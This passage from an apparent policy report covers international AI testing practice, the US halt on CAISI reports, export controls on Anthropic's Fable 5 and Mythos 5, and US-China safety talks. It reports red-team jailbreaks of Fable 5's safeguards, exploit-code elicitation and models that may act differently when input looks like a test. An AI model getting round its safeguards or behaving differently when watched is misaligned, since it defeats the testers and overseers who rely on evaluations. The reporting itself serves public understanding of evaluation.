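The guidance covers mostly the first two parts of the American draft. It largely omits the third part, on analysing and reporting results, because the members put interpretation out of scope. They also left out agents, safeguard tests, propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do), tests that need expert judgement, and studies of human uplift. They say they started with automated tests because new testers will probably run those first. They point to other organisations' guidance on several of the missing topics, including a paper on agent reliability by the same Princeton group.

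The members may find it hardest to agree on how to interpret test results, because they would use the results for different purposes. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the EU's AI Office might have to decide whether to order the developer to reduce the risk, while the American centre might want to compare the model with a Chinese rival. A shared interpretation of the 30% would give one member grounds to act against another member's companies.

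Agent tests are hard to standardize because an agent's score depends on its tools, its token budget, the software around it and the environment it works in. Several agents working together add more variables. "It's a mess," Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The American draft covers agents, so the members could have adopted that part, but they seem to have preferred to work on it longer.

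A propensity test has to predict how a model will behave outside the test, but the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR it was very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested. Safeguard tests have a different problem, which is that a method detailed enough for another institute to repeat can also help an attacker.

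With uplift studies, the obstacle is that even a well-written method is expensive to follow. Here too the US centre has moved first. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on the subject and asked for comments by 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the new federal term for AI. If the Network builds on this draft as it did on the last one, nine of its members will have to decide whether to adopt the term.

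The July guidance contains no advice on testing in several languages. This omission is harder to explain, because the February agreement included such testing and the members' joint exercises had given them more experience of it than almost anyone else had.

### Guidance, standards and law

The July guidance is not binding, even on the governments that wrote it. Formal international standards for AI come mostly from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. At the main stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The process often takes about three years, and in that time a benchmark can go from too hard for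 every model to too easy.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can be certified to it without showing how capable or dangerous its models are. The committee is also developing a series on testing, and NIST wants to influence such work with "zero drafts", texts it prepares before a standards committee has started its own. One of NIST's first two topics is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In 2025 it published an outline for a general TEVV framework that would fit with ISO/IEC's current and future testing standards. It asked readers to point out, among other things, any content that was not ready for standardisation. AI 800-2 does not seem to have gone to an ISO committee.

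European law can make voluntary texts matter much more. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they obey the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have to convince the AI Office in some other way, and since August 2026 the Office has been able to fine those that fail to. The Network notes in a footnote that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and internally and externally valid. The July guidance uses the same ideas throughout, so a tester who follows it should already have many of the records a developer would need to show the AI Office.

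The next step in Europe is a harmonised standard, which the Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the first AI standards. Those standards also mostly concern high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, rather than frontier models, so the code matters more for frontier models for now.

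| Text | Who approves it | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | NIST | Voluntary advice |
| Network guidance (July 2026) | The ten members | Voluntary advice |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, by vote | Voluntary, though customers may insist on it |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The Commission and EU member states, after experts drafted it | A recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
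| EU harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | A legal presumption of compliance |

Governments can also give voluntary guidance force through procurement. CAISI's agreement with GSA, the federal purchasing agency, includes help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and the two plan to write checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government a right to test AI products for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". If the checklists draw on AI 800-2 and the clause becomes standard, companies that want federal customers would have to take AI 800-2 into account, even though it is officially voluntary.

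### Setting practice through software

UK AISI has influenced testing practice without any vote, through Inspect, the free toolkit it released in 2024. A test written in Inspect consists mainly of a set of questions, a procedure for getting the model to answer them, and a scorer. The software sends the questions, handles errors and records the results in a common format, so testers who use it automatically follow much of the advice on logging.

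Many public benchmarks already come ready to run in Inspect, with default settings for how to phrase the instructions and extract the final answer. Testers can change these settings but often have no reason to. Two testers who keep the defaults will get comparable scores without having to agree on settings first. METR moved its time-horizon measurements from its own software to Inspect in January 2026, so the British toolkit now underlies one of the most widely quoted American measures of AI progress.

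The Network recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, because shared software prevents the errors people make when they write their own and helps others repeat a test. But a mistake in a shared benchmark, like the wrong file name in the Intercode task, affects everyone who uses it. Anyone can check and correct the code, which is a better safeguard than a proprietary tool would offer, but someone has to do the checking. The British government also pays for most of Inspect's upkeep. If it cut the funding, others could continue the project from the public code, though they would have to find the staff.

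### What a country gains when others adopt its method

When other countries adopt a testing method, companies that already use it don't have to change, while their foreign competitors have to hire people and rewrite their tests. Testing firms in the country where the method originated can sell a service they already know well. Adopting a method also means adopting its creators' decisions about what to measure. If the common test for agents covers hacking but not privacy, developers everywhere have less reason to spend money on privacy.

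Formal standards also have an advantage in trade. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers, governments must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country whose method becomes an ISO standard can use it to argue against a stricter foreign rule.

The 2025 AI Action Plan links these gains to the rivalry with China. It calls for exporting American AI to allies and for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, where it says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This claim has some basis, since by 2019 ZTE, Dahua and other Chinese companies were proposing facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt.

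Lane (2025), in a paper for NIST, describes American standards work as industry-led, voluntary and based on consensus, so it relies on persuasion. NIST has made agents a priority and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, run by the testing centre and NIST's information technology laboratory. Slides from NIST (2026) list consistent measurement of AI systems and faster adoption of AI as aims. These aims can conflict, because a strict common test for agents would help buyers compare products but might also lead some of them to delay buying.

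The EU depends less on persuasion because it controls access to a market of about 450 million people. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the European code, xAI signed the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. Most leading American developers therefore accepted the code's testing requirements without any foreign government having to endorse it. This influence may not last, since a developer may delay a product in Europe or ask Washington for help, and CAISI's orders include opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

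China uses standards at home as part of a licensing system. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI in February 2024 and turned them into a national standard the following year. The 2024 text calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies must register public chatbots before launch, and the authorities expect to see the test results. China also wants more influence abroad, and in 2024 its industry ministry and three other agencies set a target of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026.

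China has a vote in SC 42, which held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, but not in the Network. The United States and its partners can therefore agree on a testing method through the Network without China's consent. If they then propose it as an ISO standard, China will be among the countries that vote on it.

### Does the rivalry improve the methods?

There is some evidence that international competition improves testing practice. A government that wants others to use its method has to explain it, publish it and make it easy to try. CAISI published AI 800-2 as a draft and invited criticism, and the British institute gave away software. The US instructions to develop better measurements come from a plan for winning a race with China. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models also drew scrutiny that a routine domestic benchmark would not have, and the later evaluations explain their methods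 in more detail.

Rivalry is only part of the explanation. The network's members cooperated to produce the July guidance, which combines the American draft with British advice on elicitation, Singaporean advice on testing applications and references to the European code. Companies that buy AI would want reliable tests even if China had no AI industry. Competition can also discourage publication. The White House has classified the benchmark it uses to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, so that method can't become a shared standard.

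Testing guidance is already fragmented, even within one agency. By November 2026 NIST had AI 800-2 for automated benchmarks, AI 800-3 for statistics, the planned TEVV framework for standards committees, the draft on uplift, and a four-stage method for designing custom tests. NIST introduces the four-stage method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where it also asks for help defining testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The documents serve different purposes and need not contradict each other. But a small testing firm has to read several of them to find out which applies, and the Network has said it doesn't yet know which practices such firms should prioritize.

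A common testing method should still let testers choose different tasks, as CAISI and UK AISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It would save the most effort on routine matters such as log formats, version numbers and margins of error, where governments have little reason to prefer their own way.

American and Chinese testers differ most over what counts as a good answer. CAISI marks a model down for repeating Communist Party narratives, while the Chinese requirements treat content that undermines state power or "core socialist values" as a risk. On some questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen, a model can't satisfy both. A shared standard could still specify how many questions to ask, how to check the graders and how to report the uncertainty. Each side could then reproduce the other's results, although they would still give opposite scores to the same answers.

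## Secrecy and export controls among allies

Allied governments can agree on how to run a test and still refuse to share the questions, the transcripts or the model. The US government went further in June 2026, when it told its own testing centre to stop publishing reports on models. It also barred all foreign nationals from two American models for 18 days, with no public exception for allied evaluators.

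### What a test can give away

A test question can be dangerous in itself. If a biologist writes a question about the step in making a toxin where amateurs usually fail, a reader can learn from it where the difficulty lies, and from the marking guide how to get past it. A whole set of such questions would also show a foreign intelligence service which threats the government worries about and which it has overlooked. Even harmless questions stop being useful as tests if a developer trains a model on the answers.

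Some evaluation results are more dangerous to publish than others. A score of 30% on a set of hacking tasks is of little use to an attacker, but a transcript of a tester getting past a filter shows an attacker how to do it. Publishing the transcript is safer once the developer has fixed the weakness, though the same trick may still work on another company's model.

A model's weights, the parameters set by training, are the most valuable of these secrets. Anyone who steals them gets a model that was enormously expensive to train and can remove its safeguards. Giving testers an account instead of a copy of the weights leaves some risk, because someone who collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train a rival, a technique called distillation.

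These concerns can arise even with a loyal ally. The American government could trust British officials completely and still worry about a poorly protected laptop in London.

### The halt to public reports

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to its unnamed sources, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could continue testing. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but a press-release service kept a copy of NIST's text online.

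The sources described a dispute inside the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as a bid for control. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. The stated reason explains the halt's timing, but not what harm a CAISI report had done or might do.

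A second document from early June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also leaves out CAISI. It tells the military and the intelligence agencies how to adopt AI. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary. It gives the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", for publication "where appropriate". It also calls for a classified annex, and for joint attack exercises with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. It replaced a 2024 memorandum in which President Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing.

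NSPM-11 is mostly about AI that the agencies use themselves, and it takes no existing task away from CAISI. But exercises with AI companies and standard testing methods are close to what CAISI does, and the NSA has far less reason than CAISI to publish.

Members of both parties objected to the halt. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology, but asked the two men to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

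In August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific justification. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The halt probably isn't the reason, because CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published a month earlier, already contained nothing on political content. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, and there seems to have been no public reply.

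The halt was only partial, as CAISI still published assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 in July, Kimi K3 later that month in a joint report with UK AISI, and GLM-5.3 in September. The centre has also issued guidance and drafts, so Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) goes too far in stating that it has stopped publishing its research. The description is accurate for American models, because CAISI appears to have published no new assessment of one since June, though it had published little about them before then.

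The executive order may not have been the only reason for the halt. The White House said in August that the framework was ready, but as of early December there is no public sign that anyone has lifted the halt. In October, Reuters described a plan to put three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. One of the two men reportedly helped order the halt, and the plan would give him more say over when it ends.

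### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched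 both models off for everyone.

The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to a controlled item in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving an Indian engineer in Seattle access to Fable 5 would therefore have counted as an export to India. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

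The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal reasoning. Two Republicans and two Democrats described what they understood it to be in a letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They believed the department had sent an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The regulation they cite, 15 CFR 744.22(b), covers military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the department can also require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to those users. On that reading, the company needed a licence to supply a customer in Britain because the model might be passed on from there.

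The four members asked what evidence there was of military-intelligence use. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets for controlling emerging technologies. A more basic question is whether the act covers hosted models at all, since users receive answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. Ben Murphy, an editor of the Harvard Law Review, said it wasn't obvious to him that the act covered Fable 5.

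The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that this was a narrow bypass, and that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

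The administration gave a different account. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problems (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amazon's chief executive had taken the finding to senior officials himself, and Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said he agreed with the administration. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions, citing anonymous sources, a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the bypass to reach Mythos 5's abilities.

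Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Fortune (2026) reports that he described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

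The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Every model it tested, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. But all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose main product was offline. The halt prevented CAISI from publishing its results, which could have settled the matter, so the public learned of its verdict through Anthropic. If Anthropic summarised that verdict fairly, the government's testers did not think the original safeguards were weak.

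They also had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, and attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### A nationality rule and foreign evaluators

UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on 9 June that his group had built a jailbreak for single questions within hours. In two more days, the group extended it so that it sometimes worked over several steps of tool use. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* raised the possibility that this finding contributed to the order, but Anthropic's later account mentions only Amazon's finding.

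Three days after Davies's post, the order put his team in the same category as a foreign hacker, because it restricted access by citizenship regardless of why someone was using the model. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out that, while the order was in force, UK AISI could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, when the company most needed people to work on the filter.

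| Date (2026) | What changed | Effect on UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic invited outside tests of Fable 5 | Tested its safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce barred all foreign nationals | No lawful access without a licence |
| 26 June | US government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations | None announced |
| 30 June | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | Export order no longer an obstacle |
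| 1 July | Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide | Could use the public version |
| Late July | | Tested Mythos 5 |

The public record doesn't show when UK AISI regained access to Mythos 5, or whether it had a licence in June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to Glasswing's international partners. The institute therefore lost access for at most about six weeks, and not at all if it had a licence.

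Even a short absence may have mattered, because Anthropic would have been building and testing its new filter at the time. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for the two models lists several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That could reflect what CAISI allows companies to publish rather than its skill. Still, a filter that both institutes had attacked would have deserved more confidence than one that CAISI tested alone.

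The institutes continued to work together after the order. Their joint report on Kimi K3, published on 23 July, included results for American models with safeguards disabled, so any sharing the order interrupted had resumed at least in part within a few weeks.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. Five Democratic senators, including Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They argued that allies unsure whether American models will stay available will plan around that uncertainty, perhaps by adopting Chinese models, and asked how the government would avoid cutting off users in partner countries. In Britain, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat called the shutdown an inevitable result of code becoming a matter of sovereignty.

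Washington has made exceptions for close allies before. In April 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for many sensitive exports to Britain and Australia as part of the AUKUS defence partnership. A standing licence for named testing institutes would be narrower. It could have let UK AISI's testers keep working in June while the ban applied to everyone else.

### Who saw Mythos Preview early

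Some allies may never get access to a model if the company has to invite them. UK AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview early enough to publish results in April 2026, the month Anthropic introduced it.

There is little public information about access to the model outside Britain. Neither Anthropic nor the governments seem to have published a list of the states that received it, and no EU body appears to have published a test of it. The EU may still have had access, since an agency can test a model without publishing anything about it, as CAISI usually does with American models.

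Like everyone else, the EU AI Office could only ask for Mythos Preview in April, because the Commission couldn't enforce its power to demand a model until 2 August. Lawyers could also have argued over whether a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners was on the European market. A government without access had to rely on what others, chiefly UK AISI, published.

### The cases for and against secrecy

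The best argument for secrecy is that publishing some evidence would destroy its value. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was using a particular jailbreak, explaining how it knew would prompt the group to change its methods. A similar concern may explain why the evidence in June was given verbally, though nobody has confirmed it. An official who has to act within hours also can't wait for a report that outsiders could check.

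Secrecy also helps testers get access. Developers voluntarily send CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, partly because they expect it to be discreet. If every weakness went into a public report, a company might send its model later or keep the safeguards on. Publication can also help people who want to misuse a model. On 10 June, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, a well-known jailbreaker posted a method that he said defeated Fable 5's safety controls on X, where anyone could read it before Anthropic had dealt with it.

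The first argument against secrecy is that a developer can't correct mistakes in evidence it hasn't seen. In June, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a finding that the government never published. They included people who defend computer systems from attack. More than 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls and argued that the order had taken the best models away from these defenders.

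Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained "in the public eye". Allies have a similar but more practical complaint, because they can't plan for restrictions without knowing the criteria.

Britain's experience suggests that a government can safely publish a good deal. UK AISI released detailed results on hacking throughout the American halt, and nobody seems to have publicly traced an attack to one of its reports. Such a link would be hard to detect, so this is only modest evidence.

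In July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, never refused to build working exploits in ten tasks that weren't framed as malicious. That finding is more useful to a criminal than a score for an American model whose developer can add filters or close accounts. If it was safe to publish, danger to the public can't be the main reason for withholding scores for such American models. The main reason could be to protect companies' secrets, but a short report with the scores and the margin of error would reveal few of them.

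There is a good case for keeping prompts, jailbreaks and unfixed weaknesses secret, but a much weaker one for withholding whole reports indefinitely.

### Selective disclosure and intelligence channels

Canada has proposed a middle course for the Network called selective disclosure, in which members withhold only the dangerous details. For a biology test, a government could publish the number of questions, the grading method and the score. It could let another institute read the logs and a sample of the questions, but show the marking guide only to specialists with security clearances.

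UK AISI and CAISI's report on Kimi K3 gave pooled scores for "the most cyber-capable" American models without naming them, and said that the best two finished the simulated company network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Readers can see how far behind Kimi K3 was without learning which American model is best at hacking, but they can't check whether the institutes picked the right models for the comparison.

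It is hard to decide which test results are too dangerous to publish. The agency that ran the test usually decides, and it may be tempted to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. A second institute could read the withheld material and state publicly whether it agrees with the decision. That would work best between institutes that already trust each other, such as the American and British ones.

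Publishing only scores would also hide the testers' own errors. In the Network's pilot, the teams had to read each other's code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed.

Intelligence services already have ways to share details they can't publish. NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing American intelligence findings about threatening foreign AI with allies, "as appropriate". This could help an ally judge a Chinese model but not an American one, because the findings concern foreign technology.

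Such channels also leave out much of the Network. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but the Network's other six members do not. Some of those six have their own agreements with the United States, but these seldom cover the university researchers and civilian engineers who run AI tests. A recipient of intelligence normally needs the sender's permission to pass it on, so an evaluator might learn of a weakness and be unable to tell the developer, the only one who can fix it.

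UK AISI is better placed than most institutes to handle secret information. According to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

### Testing without seeing the secrets

In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analysing data without its owner handing it over. The aim is to run evaluations when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay secret, according to Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. CAISI plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

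OpenMined's main tool is PySyft. The owner of secret data puts it on a server and gives an outside researcher made-up data in the same format. The researcher writes a program that works on the made-up data, then submits it. The owner reads the program to make sure it won't reveal too much, runs it on the real data, and sends back only the result.

This protects one side's secret, whereas a government test of an unreleased model has two: the questions and the weights. One solution is a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The test would run like this:

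1. The developer and the government agree on a program that asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs a score.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of the program it is running, and each side checks it.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the government sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs, releases the score and deletes the rest.

The government can test a model without showing the developer its questions or holding the model's weights. If a third party agreed, an ally could add its own questions in the same way.

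The score still reveals some information, especially if someone can ask for several scores. Suppose a set of 200 questions includes one about a particular toxin. An ally asks how many the model got right and is told 140. It then asks for the total without the toxin question and is told 139, so it knows that the model can answer that question.

A common defence, differential privacy, adds random noise to each reply. For a count that any one question can change by at most one, the usual (Laplace) noise has a standard deviation of:

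√2 ÷ ε

A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 questions, or 1.4 percentage points on a set of 200. That is tolerable, since the score already has a standard error of about 3 points. But under the simplest accounting, every reply uses up part of the same privacy budget. If ten replies share a total of 0.5 equally, each gets ε = 0.05, and the standard deviation rises to about 28 questions, or 14 points, which is too much for most purposes.

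Enclaves also make mistakes harder to find. The testers can't read the transcripts to see whether the model misunderstood a question or the grader rejected a correct answer, unless they agree to reveal some of the secrets. Trying the program on harmless questions first would catch formatting errors but not a fault in a secret question. Agents are even harder to test this way, because many need tools, several machines or the internet, and an enclave is safe partly because so little goes in or out.

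The signed record can show that a particular file of weights was tested, but not whether the company will sell that version or which filters it will add. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract data from supposedly secure processors, and the governments most likely to want a frontier model's weights have the resources to look for more.

The technology would not settle the legal question from June either. If a British official sends encrypted questions to an American model and receives only a score, lawyers would still have to decide whether a foreign national has had access to the model.

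## Testing and safety contacts between the United States and China

China has no single equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. An association represents China at international AI safety meetings, several state-linked laboratories test models, and a regulator decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. None of these bodies belongs to the Network.

### Who tests models in China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. It has eight founding members, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed to have government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

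CnAISDA brings Chinese evaluators together with people from the Network's countries. In July 2026 it held a closed workshop on evaluation and standards in Shanghai, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). About 70 people took part, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, used the workshop to call for open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations, which is close to what the Network's members had agreed in February.

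Three of CnAISDA's founding members do test models: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues report that the tests look for risks ranging from answers that harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

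CAICT runs its safety assessments in rounds. It invited companies to register for the first round of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that CAICT has also widened its benchmark to cover frontier risks and agents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) presents the Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on frontier risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing, did the biological and chemical tests for the report, which cites Britain's Inspect toolkit. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier-risk benchmark that another state-linked body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, released in February 2026.

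Concordia AI also monitors models regularly. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold. In November it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written with staff of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Working with a developer gives it inside knowledge, but could also make it harder for Concordia to criticise the company.

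The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the compulsory part of the system, a filing process for public services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the words of a standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies must file before launch, so Chinese officials can block the release of a public chatbot, which no member of the Network can do under its AI rules.

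The Chinese authorities use that power mainly to control content. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes how political requirements have increasingly become part of the technical standards. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for testing. This is plausible, though Chinese companies have an interest in saying so.

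Official priorities in China may be changing. AI Safety in China noted that a report by a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. But by September 2026, the regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats.

CnAISDA is most like France's INESIA, which also brings together existing organisations, and CAICT's assessments are most like the work of a Network institute. China differs most from Britain in what it publishes. It seems to have no counterpart to the detailed reports UK AISI publishes on models it tested before release, so outsiders can't tell how hard Chinese testers try to elicit dangerous abilities.

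### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Direct government contact on AI safety then largely stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two sides agreed to start a new dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

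Trump and Xi added a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit in September. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments' accounts otherwise largely match, with both describing a channel for incidents, talks on risks and benefits, and another exchange by November.

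Neither government has publicly defined an incident. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, two days before the leaders met again, it was also unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

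Testing was on the American agenda for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials then described the results in different ways:

- The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.
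- Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).
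- Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

None of these statements mentions testing. The leaders discussed AI before the end of November, but as of 21 November there was no public sign that the dialogue had held a separate working session or that the two countries had exchanged testing methods. Brookings' invitation to a 23 November event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), described both the dialogue and the channel as still moving forward.

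A working session would need people with testing skills and people with authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries these are often different people. Bessent can speak for the President, for example, but his department doesn't employ the testers at CAISSI. Responsibilities also keep changing. By late November Trump had replaced the National Cyber Director, whose office helps run the American testing process.

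### What rivals can share

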